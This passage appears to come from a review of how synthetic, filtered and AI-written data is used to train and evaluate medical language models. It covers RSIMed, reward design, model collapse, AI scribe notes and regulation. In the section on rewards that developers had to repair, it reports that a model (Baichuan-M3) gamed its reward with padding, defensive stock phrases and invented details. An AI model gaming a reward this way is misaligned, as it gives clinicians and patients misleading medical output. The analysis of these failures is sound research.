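A correct diagnosis worded differently from the reference scores at most 0.80. A wrong diagnosis in the right format scores at least 0.28, because even the lowest grades add points, and about 0.40 if the judge gives its reasoning full marks. Only differences within the group count, so the format points stop mattering once all eight answers use the format. Dai and colleagues tested only these fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the solver's gain came from better diagnosis and how much from matching the reference wording.

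The system filters questions and uses the answers' scores for reinforcement learning, so this is not reward-model filtering in the strict sense. The preparatory stage, or warm start, is closer to it. The base model was given real cases with their diagnoses and wrote up to 12 explanations for each case. A program kept up to three that reached the right diagnosis, had a suitable format and length, did not reveal that the model had been told the answer, and were not near copies of each other.

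### Where the gain came from

Dai and colleagues tested the models on 2,452 hospital admissions with rare diseases. Their control runs for the 27-billion-parameter model started from the same warm start as the main run:

| Training | Reported accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | – |
| Warm start only | 42.1% | – |
| Warm start, then reinforcement learning on real labelled cases | 46.3% | 13.3% |
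| Warm start, then reinforcement learning on 15,000 generated questions written in advance | 44.1% | 35.9% |
| Full method, with new questions throughout | 51.6% | no collapse |

Training on the real labelled cases alone accounts for 12.9 of the 18.2 points gained, if it stops at the right time. The full method, which mixes these cases with generated questions, adds the other 5.3. Without the warm start, reinforcement learning on the model's own questions reached only 35.0%, so the generated questions seem to help mainly after the model has learned the task from real cases. The smaller model gained much more from reinforcement learning, rising from 26.1% to 28.8% with the warm start and to 48.8% with the full method.

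In the larger model, reinforcement learning corrected 329 cases that the warm-start model had misdiagnosed, but it also introduced errors in 98 cases, nearly a tenth of those the warm-start model had diagnosed correctly.

Both trained models did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whose best setting reached 39.9%. But GPT-5.6 was not trained on this task, while the trained models had learned from other patients at the same hospital and could have learned how its staff label diagnoses. A language model, GPT-5.5-Chat, graded the test answers, and Dai and colleagues do not report comparing its grades with doctors' judgements.

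The full method produced the version that was best at diagnosis, but this version was slightly worse than the untrained model at other clinical work. It scored 0.280 on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 consultation, writing and research tasks from physicians, while the untrained model scored 0.291. The paper's abstract reports an improvement to 0.303, but that score is from a different version that skipped the warm start and is much weaker at diagnosis.

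### A different kind of collapse

The collapses in the table are falls in accuracy during a single run of reinforcement learning, not the gradual loss of diversity known as model collapse. The larger fall happened with real cases, so generated questions cannot have caused it. Dai and colleagues do not report whether the solver's answers became less varied or whether the rarest diagnoses disappeared first, so the runs provide little evidence for or against model collapse.

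Dai and colleagues argue that a fixed set of questions has limited variety, so further training adds no knowledge once the solver has learned what the set contains. This would explain a plateau better than a fall to 13.3%, far below the untrained model. Unstable training is another possible cause. They did not tune the training settings for any run, and a lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse.

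The run on 15,000 fixed questions may have failed before using all of them. The main run had 197 accuracy tests and used roughly 300 questions between tests. The fixed-pool run had 32 tests, so if the interval was the same, it had used only about 10,000 questions by the end. The fixed-pool run also lacked the feedback that adjusts difficulty to the solver's progress, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of new questions from that of better-matched ones.

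### Errors among the accepted questions

To check the validator, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-5.5-Chat 200 accepted and 200 rejected items without saying which were which. Of the accepted items, 53 were real cases and 147 were generated questions. Excluding those it was unsure about, GPT-5.5-Chat rated 84.1% of the generated questions as valid. The small sample alone gives a margin of error of about six points, before counting any mistakes by GPT-5.5-Chat. At that rate, around 7,000 of the 43,698 generated questions they analysed from the main run would be faulty.

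The validator also kept 99.1% of the valid questions, which is unsurprising for such a lenient check, but Dai and colleagues do not report what share of the invalid ones it caught. The breakdown point from Feng and colleagues depends on the ratio between these two rates, so one rate alone is not enough to judge the filter. Dai and colleagues also did no training run without the validator.

Faulty answer keys also complicate the finding that a model learns more from its own questions than from those of stronger models. Without the warm start, training on questions from four external models led to accuracies between 30.9% and 34.4%, compared with 35.0% for the model's own questions. The gap to the best external model is about 15 cases out of 2,452, too small for single runs to establish a difference. On HealthBench Professional, at least one external model's questions led to a higher score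 than the model's own, 0.308 against 0.303.

Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the questions. Before training, the smaller model gave a mix of right and wrong answers to 36% of its own short-answer questions but only 22% of those written by GPT-5.5, so it had more to learn from its own. However, a wrong answer key can also produce mixed results, and GPT-5.5 agreed with 95.6% of its own keys but only 84.9% of the smaller model's. Among the questions that GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all eight attempts, the smaller model gave mixed answers to 31% of its own and 22% of GPT-5.5's, so most of the difference in difficulty appears to be real.

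### Results for groups of rare diseases

RSIMed is unusual in reporting results by type of disease. The table compares the untrained 27-billion-parameter model with the three versions trained with reinforcement learning, using checkpoints taken before any collapse.

| Disease group | Cases | Untrained | Real cases | Fixed questions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 695 | 54.8% | 63.5% | 60.9% | 68.1% |
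| Endocrine and metabolic | 494 | 16.4% | 46.4% | 37.4% | 41.3% |
| Nervous system | 388 | 38.9% | 48.7% | 47.9% | 58.8% |
| Blood and immune | 223 | 33.2% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Circulatory | 141 | 15.6% | 25.9% | 24.8% | 34.0% |
| Infections | 102 | 29.4% | 28.6% | 29.4% | 34.3% |
| Digestive | 88 | 26.1% | 26.6% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Other | 321 | 17.8% | 21.3% | 22.1% | 24.9% |

The full method improved results for every disease group, but for endocrine and metabolic diseases, training on real cases alone did better. Each group combines many diseases, so a large gain can come from a few frequent ones while the model still misses the rarest. All the test cases involved rare diseases, so the results don't show whether diagnosis of common conditions got worse. Dai and colleagues give no results by sex, age or ethnicity, and they warn that the models may reflect the patients and practices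 of the single American centre that supplied the records.

The generated questions did not always relate to the rare diseases. In a sample of 1,584, 29% concerned the diagnosis recorded for the original patient, 25% concerned a related condition, and 37% had no identifiable link to the case. One record listed a diagnosis of epilepsy. The proposer used this record four times during training, each time writing questions about alcohol withdrawal, a common cause of seizures. The questions became more specific, moving from the first choice of drug to what to do when that drug fails, but they still concerned the wrong condition.

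### A direct comparison with unfiltered data

*Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison that RSIMed lacks. Huang, Wang and colleagues generated multiple-choice questions from the images, captions and text of open-access medical papers. Their default generator was GLM-4.5V, a 108-billion-parameter model, and a verifier model then scored each question.

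The verifier first applied seven pass-or-fail tests, such as whether exactly one option is correct and whether the question agrees with the image. It then gave points for qualities such as concise wording and believable wrong options, and deducted points for faults. A question needed about 97% of the available points to be kept. The filter kept 13,087 of 23,635 candidates (55%). Of the rejected questions, 732 failed the pass-or-fail tests, and the other 9,816 passed them but scored too low on quality.

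Huang and colleagues then trained two smaller Qwen models on 5,000 questions with or without this check and averaged their accuracy over six tests:

| Model | Before training | Unfiltered questions | Filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 49.1% | 54.7% | 55.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | 53.5% | 57.3% | 57.6% |

Most of the improvement came from training on generated questions, even without filtering. Filtering raised the average score by 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one, which did worse on four of the six tests. The larger model's average rose mainly because its accuracy on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, went from 75.0% to 77.2%. These percentages imply a test of 272 questions, so the gain was six answers. The results therefore don't support the abstract's claim that verification is necessary.

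Guha and colleagues also found little benefit from filtering a strong teacher's output. Outside medicine, *SynthRL* (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 55.8% to 57.2%, a gain similar to that of the smaller model here, when the model in training checked generated visual reasoning problems. When a different model checked them, accuracy was 55.7%, no better than without a check.

More filtered data did not always help either. The smaller model did best with 5,000 questions and slightly worse with all 13,087, while the larger one improved a little further with the full set, to 58.2%. Huang and colleagues describe the range of imaging methods and body regions in their questions, but their comparison of filtered and unfiltered data does not cover patient groups or rare conditions.

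### Selecting reasoning with a known answer

Other developers avoid invented answer keys by generating only the reasoning. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024), an early example, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the model's response with a reference answer and returned true or false. The verifier in *ReasonMed* (2025), a dataset of 370,000 examples, was given the correct answer too, but it also checked whether the reasoning identified the important clinical factors, considered every option and avoided factual errors. *MedVLThinker* (2025) instead used a program, which scored each of the model's eight attempts at a question +1 if the answer was correct and in the expected format and −1 otherwise.

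The Chinese company Baichuan combined several such checks for *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a medical model with 32 billion parameters. The developers collected more than four million examples, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the complex reasoning in them. Verifiers rejected wrong answers where a correct answer was available, and several models voted on ambiguous cases. After this and other cleaning, two million examples remained, about a fifth of them medical. The developers don't report comparing the model with one trained on the unfiltered data.

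The first stage of reinforcement learning used only questions for which advanced language models gave the same answer as the answer key. This filter removes many questions with wrong answer keys, but it also removes questions where the key is right and the models are wrong. Those probably include some of the unusual diagnoses that are most important for a medical model to learn.

### Predicting the next step in uncommon cases

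*MedUPS* (Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues, 2026) also studied unusual patients but trained models to predict the next step in a case instead of the final diagnosis. GPT-4o divided 5,802 published case reports into short pieces in chronological order. DeepSeek-R1 wrote questions that the next piece of a report would answer, such as which test to order, and then answered them using only the earlier pieces. An automated judge compared each answer with the next piece of the report and kept the 21,874 of 46,447 (47%) that matched.

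This filter favours cases that developed as DeepSeek-R1 predicted. Reports of uncommon cases are often worth publishing because the case took a surprising turn, and the filter is likely to remove the decisions made at those turns. The test questions went through the same filter, so a model could score well without learning to handle surprises. Ben Shoham and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered questions.

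The retained questions then served for reinforcement learning, in which another automated judge, DeepSeek-Chat, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on four criteria:

reward = (3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) / 14

An answer is "grounded" if it invents no findings. A correct and complete answer that is too vague gets 12/14 (0.86). A wrong answer that gets no points for completeness still gets 6/14 (0.43) if it is as specific as the reference and invents nothing. Ben Shoham and colleagues chose the weights in advance and never varied them, and they acknowledge that they don't know how sensitive the results are to the weights.

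They also fine-tuned each model on the same questions with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers. The table shows accuracy on 500 test questions.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.2% | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-3-8B | 37.8% | 50.0% | 44.4% |

Both methods improved all three models, although reinforcement learning helped the medical model, HuatuoGPT-3-8B, less than the other method did. DeepSeek-Chat supplied the reward and, with a stricter prompt, also graded the test. When GPT-5.6 graded the best model's answers instead, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 58.0%. That 9.2-point drop is larger than the model's 5.8-point lead over GPT-5.6, so Ben Shoham and colleagues do not claim that the lead would hold under a different judge. They did not regrade the untrained model, so the training gain under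 a different judge is also unknown.

Many of the decisions marked wrong were not bad decisions. For one patient with a lump beside the knee, the best model recommended an MRI scan, and the judge marked it wrong because the doctors had done an X-ray and an ultrasound first. Another language model classified the best model's failures and attributed only a few, 2% of all test decisions, to clear clinical errors. No clinician checked this classification. Ben Shoham and colleagues could not establish which patient populations their data cover, because case reports often leave out such details.

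### Rewards that developers had to repair

The later stages of Baichuan-M2's training used a reward for open-ended answers. For each prompt, a model wrote a list of criteria with weights from −10 to 10, and an automated judge checked which ones the response met. On 100 test cases, the generated criteria agreed 92.7% of the time with those that medical experts selected. But GPT-4.1 did the comparison, and it counted two criteria as agreeing if they covered the same general aspect of care.

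The same company's next report, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), says the model had learned to raise its score with long answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details. This is reward over-optimisation, which the developers attribute to criteria that were predictable because they depended only on the question.

One remedy was a second reward for factual accuracy. A model split each response into separate claims, and another searched medical sources for evidence for or against each one. The version trained without this reward scored higher on HealthBench, 66.2 against 65.1, but evidence contradicted 4.68% of its claims, compared with 2.45% for the final model. A developer who chose by HealthBench score alone would have picked the version with nearly twice the rate of contradicted claims.

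The factual penalty applies fully only to responses that already score well on the other criteria. If R is that score, between 0 and 1, and F is the weighted share of claims that are false or unsupported, the total reward is

total = R − F / (1 + e^(−50(R − 0.85)))

The developers made the penalty weaker at low scores so that it would not make the model overcautious before the model had learned to reason. Below a score of 0.75, the penalty almost disappears. Suppose 30% of the claims in each of two responses to the same prompt are false. The response with R = 0.95 gets a total of 0.65, while a worse one with R = 0.70 keeps 0.70. Few responses contain that many false claims, but the formula penalizes them least on the hardest cases, where low scores are most likely.

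Another remedy was to add criteria during training. An automated agent looked for faults in high-scoring responses and drafted new criteria, which human experts approved. A criterion became active only if the model violated it often, and the developers retired it once violations had almost stopped. This is a sensible way to catch widespread habits such as padding, but a dangerous mistake about one rare disease might never be frequent enough to activate a criterion.

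*Baichuan-M3* also describes a filter on generated consultations. Training divided a consultation into four stages: taking the history, listing possible diagnoses, ordering tests and making the diagnosis. A generated stage was used in the next one only if a verifier scored it above a threshold. If, for example, ordinary cases passed each of the three transitions 80% of the time and unusual ones 60%, an unusual presentation that made up 5% of cases at the start would make up only 2.2% of those that reached the diagnosis stage. The developers tested several parts of their method separately, but not this filter.

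The successor, *Baichuan-M4* (2026), is rewarded for individual parts of a consultation, such as recognising a risk in time. Shorter consultations earn extra reward only if their medical quality is high enough, which discourages the model from skipping questions to finish sooner. The developers report a hallucination rate of 3.3%, compared with 3.5% for *Baichuan-M3*, but no experiments separating the effect of the new reward from other changes. They list rare diseases and atypical presentations among the model's weaknesses and attribute both to the distribution of the training and evaluation data.

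The developers tested skin diagnosis on 4,893 images from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection that includes skin type labels. The model's first diagnosis was exactly right for 30.8% of the images, but the developers give no separate results for lighter and darker skin.

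## Reviews of the literature and evidence from health systems

Developers mostly test their own systems on data they chose, so their results may not hold for other clinical tasks. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) compared results from 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025 on generated medical images. Models trained only on generated images usually did worse than models trained on real ones. Adding generated images to real ones usually helped a little.

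| Measure | Median change after adding generated images |
|---|---|
| Precision | +7.8% |
| F1 | +5.5% |
| Sensitivity | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| Area under the curve | +4.0% |
| Specificity (share of healthy cases correctly cleared) | +1.5% |
| Dice coefficient | +1.2% |

The Dice coefficient measures performance in segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or a tumour. It is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. Its median change with generated images alone was −10.2%. All these changes are relative to the result with real images, so an accuracy of 80% would rise to about 83.4%, and a Dice coefficient of 0.80 would fall to about 0.72.

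The medians are rough because they give every comparison equal weight, whatever the number of patients, and one study could supply several comparisons. More than 80% of the studies left out the sample size or any measure of uncertainty, which ruled out a proper meta-analysis. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues judged that 60 studies had a low risk of bias, 67 raised some concerns and 33 raised serious concerns. These counts are approximate, because the two reviewers initially gave the same rating only 55% of the time. A recurring concern was that researchers may not have kept the generator's training images separate from the test images. If so, the generated images could carry information about the test patients and inflate the gain.

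Some of the gain may also be achievable without generating images. The gain is measured against using real images alone, and in the lymph-node experiment by Ktena and colleagues, randomly altering the colours of real images worked almost as well as generating new ones.

### One round of training

The review covers a single step, in which a generator learns from real images and a diagnostic model then learns from the generator's output. Most of these diagnostic models produce a label or an outline, which cannot serve as training images for the next generator, so the process ends there. A 4% gain in accuracy therefore does not indicate whether collapse would occur by the fifth round.

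The review contains just as little about reward models. It compares real images with generated images and with a mix of the two, but it does not compare filtered with unfiltered images. Researchers did not assess image quality in 47 of the 160 studies, and people looked at the images in only 50.

*AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a broader narrative review, does discuss filtering. It describes a "bias amplification chain" in which bias in the labels passes to the generator and then to quality control. The chain also includes selection bias introduced by quality control, which is the mechanism most relevant to reward-model filtering. But Tian and colleagues call the chain a heuristic and its links conceptual, so the review adds no evidence that the chain operates in practice.

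### AI-written notes in hospitals

AI-written text is already entering medical records. For a feedback loop to exist outside the laboratory, developers also have to train on those records.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a survey of 2,203 hospitals from April to October 2025. Of these, 77% used generative AI, 73% had ambient documentation, in which a program listens to the consultation and drafts the note, and 34% used AI to write discharge summaries for patients. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024, counting only tools built into the records system. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, so use of these tools roughly doubled in a year.

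A hospital counts as a user even if only a few of its doctors use the tool, so the share of notes that AI writes is much lower than the share of hospitals that use it. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of notes in 14 emergency departments of one American health system. Half the clinicians used the tool, but it contributed to only 8.6% of 315,242 notes. The paper's figures are not quite consistent, since 8.6% implies about 27,000 notes, but a table lists 42,610 visits with AI documentation, or 16% of the visits it covers. Ten of the 14 months studied came before the general rollout, so the share has probably risen since.

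Individual clinicians have adopted these tools more slowly than hospitals have. HealthDay (2026) summarises a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 21% of whom had adopted an AI scribe. In the British survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 14% of 1,003 general practitioners were using one in August 2025, and another 39% intended to start soon.

Physicians leave most AI-drafted text in the record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a pilot with 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis. They changed a median of 9% of the words and signed 15% of the notes without edits. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors deleted about 5% of the generated words, though they often added their own. These drafts needed far less correction than those from the small models in He and colleagues'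 experiments.

Light editing is reasonable when a draft is good, but it makes the physician's signature a weak filter for errors. The Davis physicians examined 356 drafts closely and found that 18% had omissions, 11.5% had invented content, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm. The pilot did not measure how many of these errors remain after ordinary review.

Clinical notes were repetitive before AI scribes arrived. According to the American Medical Association, a study of 104 million notes from 2015 to 2020 found that half the text duplicated earlier notes about the same patient. AI may even reduce copying, since Kashiouris and colleagues found copied content in 9.4% of AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of the others. A developer who treats older notes as clean, independent human writing overestimates their quality.

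### AI-written text in the medical literature

Medical developers also train on published papers, and here AI involvement is far more common. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.2 million open-access papers. They tracked 379 words that became more frequent after ChatGPT's release, and used the years 2018 to 2022 to project how often people would have used each word without AI. If q is the share of papers that contain a word and h is the projected share, then

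share of papers with AI involvement ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against a projected 33%. Dividing the 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts projected not to contain the word implies that at least 25% were AI-assisted. This is a minimum because the formula assumes that every AI-assisted abstract contains the word. Holzwarth and colleagues came closer to the true share by counting papers that contained any of a larger set of words, since almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one.

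For full papers, the estimate rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and reached 89% in December 2025. A paper counts even if AI only polished a single section, so 89% is not the share of the literature that AI wrote. In 255-word passages from the methods sections, the figure was 32%. The projection also becomes less reliable over time, because people may pick up the style of language models in their own writing.

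Several of the medical systems in the previous section, including RSIMed, used such text. It contaminates the data less severely than an invented case history does, because an edited sentence can still report a real finding about a real patient.

Removing AI-assisted papers could do more harm than keeping them. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in 28% of 2025 papers from the United Kingdom and 85% of those from South Korea, where authors more often use AI to write in a second language. A filter that rejected AI-sounding papers would remove a far larger share of Korean research than of British research, including much of the evidence about Korean patients.

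### From the record to the training set

There is little evidence for the second condition. A limited search found no documented case in which AI-written notes from routine care entered a training set and made a clinical model worse. This could still plausibly happen at Abridge, which supplied the tool in the 14 emergency departments and is developing a clinical model with the chipmaker Nvidia. mHealthSpot's *Abridge launches a patient-centered AI platform* describes the training material as de-identified clinical data, and PYMNTS's *Nvidia Taps Abridge to Train AI on Real Doctor Visits* emphasises recorded conversations. Neither description makes clear whether the material includes notes that Abridge's tool drafted. Training on the conversations would avoid much of the problem, because patients and doctors produced them.

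AI-written notes can also affect later AI output without any retraining. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* tested this by adding AI summaries to the records of 300 hospital admissions and having other language models write the hospital course. When the summaries made up half of the record, an automated judge rated the hospital courses about half a point less accurate, on a five-point scale, than when the added text was copied from human notes. Having AI reword human notes without changing their content had no such effect, so the drop in accuracy came from what the summaries included or left out.

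The researchers also inserted an unconfirmed diagnosis, worded as a possibility. The main model repeated it in 25% of its summaries when it was related to the patient's condition and in 16% when it was not. A clinician reviewed 24 of these cases and judged that 14 did contain an unsupported diagnosis. The model repeated seven of those, and the clinician thought that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. If a developer later trained on such records, the repeated diagnosis would look like two separate observations.

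Developers who use reward-model filtering know which samples are generated, so they can limit the share of generated data and compare training runs with and without it. They cannot do this with unlabelled scribe notes, which only a busy clinician has reviewed. However, each scribe note starts from a real consultation, so new information about patients keeps coming in. The image-to-report loop by He and colleagues collapsed despite receiving real X-rays, but no human corrected its reports.

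Developers can mix filtered data with hospital records to prevent model collapse, but AI may have drafted some of those records. If half of the training data comes from records and AI drafted 16% of them, only 42% of the training data is real. A filter that scores samples by their distance from these records will also favour samples that resemble AI writing.

### Marking records and setting some aside

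The most detailed proposal for separating AI-assisted text from text written by clinicians alone is the Data Purity Standard, from the viewpoint article *Clinical Model Autophagy*. Under this standard, the records system would automatically attach a tamper-evident mark to every AI-assisted entry, either in hidden metadata or through a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Hospitals would also maintain "Human Vaults", separate stores of signed records that clinicians wrote without generative AI. Developers would train on the vaults or use them to correct a model that had drifted.

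The article, by Pei Fan Shih, reports no experiment and relies heavily on the preprint by He and colleagues for clinical evidence. Shih calls the standard exploratory and lists several objections to it. Older hospital systems would be expensive to adapt and might not be able to read each other's marks. Excluding AI-assisted notes would shrink the training data. The vaults could preserve biases in older records, so Shih wants demographic audits. Physicians short of time might also verify records without reading them.

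A yes-or-no label for machine writing also describes most notes poorly. A note in which a doctor has changed 9% of the words mixes human and machine writing, and each edit makes a pattern in the word choice harder to detect. Metadata could instead record which sentences the doctor changed, which would be more useful.

The vaults would also have a selection problem. In the study by Kashiouris and colleagues, patients in the most urgent category made up 1.0% of visits with AI documentation and 1.9% of visits without it, and children made up 19% and 24%. A vault of unassisted notes from those departments would therefore contain too many critically ill patients and children, while a dataset of AI-assisted notes would contain too few. As more clinicians adopt the tools, the vaults would also hold fewer records of new treatments.

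Detection is an alternative where no mark exists. In *The detectability paradox*, clinical experts recognised AI-written reports with only 60% accuracy, while an automated classifier reached 98%. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 notes and the classifier is right about 98% of each kind. Filtering with it would miss 20 AI notes and discard 180 human ones. That is a good result for most purposes, but notes that a doctor has edited would be harder to classify, and the 180 discarded notes might not be a random sample of the human ones.

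*Who's afraid of synthetic data?* suggests a "synthetic data card" for data that developers generate on purpose. The card would list the real sources, the versions of the generating models, the mixture of real and generated data, quality and fairness test results, and the intended uses. Filling in the card takes less work than marking every hospital note, and the developer already has the information. For filtered data, the card should also give the reward model, the selection rule and the share of samples rejected in each patient group.

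### Underserved patients and scarce data

Some ethicists object to adding generated records for underrepresented groups, even when developers document it well. Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, gives the example of a dataset in which people from deprived areas make up 0.5% of the records but 15% of the population. To close that gap in a dataset of 10,000 records, a developer would have to add about 1,700 generated records to the group's 50 real ones, so 97% of the group's records would be artificial. Baggio argues that the result would look fair while repeating the biases of the source data, and that it would discourage hospitals from removing the barriers that kept these patients out of research.

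Baggio presents no new data and concedes that an opaque generator might reduce bias in some cases. She argues that the uncertainty is itself an ethical problem because patients bear the risk. This is a reasonable argument for testing each system before use, but a weaker one against generated data in general, since generated images have narrowed gaps between patient groups in some experiments.

Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, make a similar point about tables of patient data. They warn against generating 1,000 records from ten Native American patients. If one in ten people in that population has a certain trait, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten patients has it, and generating more records from them cannot add it. Koul and colleagues suggest limits that developers could test, including a loss of sensitivity of no more than 5% in under-represented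 groups. Such a limit is hard to check in small groups, because even with 100 cases and a sensitivity of 80%, the standard error is four percentage points.

Koul and colleagues see clear advantages in generated data where privacy law prevents hospitals from pooling their records. The other main argument for generated data is that real data can be scarce. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, researchers had only 181 bone scans from one centre, and a model trained on them did little better than guessing. Generated scans improved its performance on data from elsewhere, although the low baseline left plenty of room for improvement. In *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, researchers replaced real training images with generated ones in steps of 10%. Their leukaemia classifiers remained about as accurate on real patients even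 when all the training images were generated. This is better than the typical result in the 160-study review, which excluded microscope images.

Using generated data does not guarantee privacy, because a generator can memorise patient records. Koul and colleagues note that the risk rises as generated records become more like real ones. Filtering can make this worse, because a filter that keeps the samples closest to real records is also the most likely to keep near-copies of real patients' records. Developers using such a filter should check for copies after filtering.

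### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed training data in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft contains recommendations for companies that want to market AI devices, and states that they are nonbinding and not for implementation. According to MedDeviceGuide, a commercial guide for manufacturers, reviewers expect procedures to ensure that training data is uncorrupted, properly labelled and representative of the patients the device is for. The guide calls these "key requirements", which is too strong for a draft.

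The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, treats AI medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk systems and requires their training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people they will serve. Developers must describe in their technical documentation where the data came from and how they obtained and selected it, which would include any use of a reward-model filter. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

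The UK medicines and devices regulator, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published guiding principles for machine learning in 2021. One of the principles, which are not legally binding, is that datasets should represent the intended patient population. To follow it, a developer who filters training data would have to check the dataset after the filter has run.
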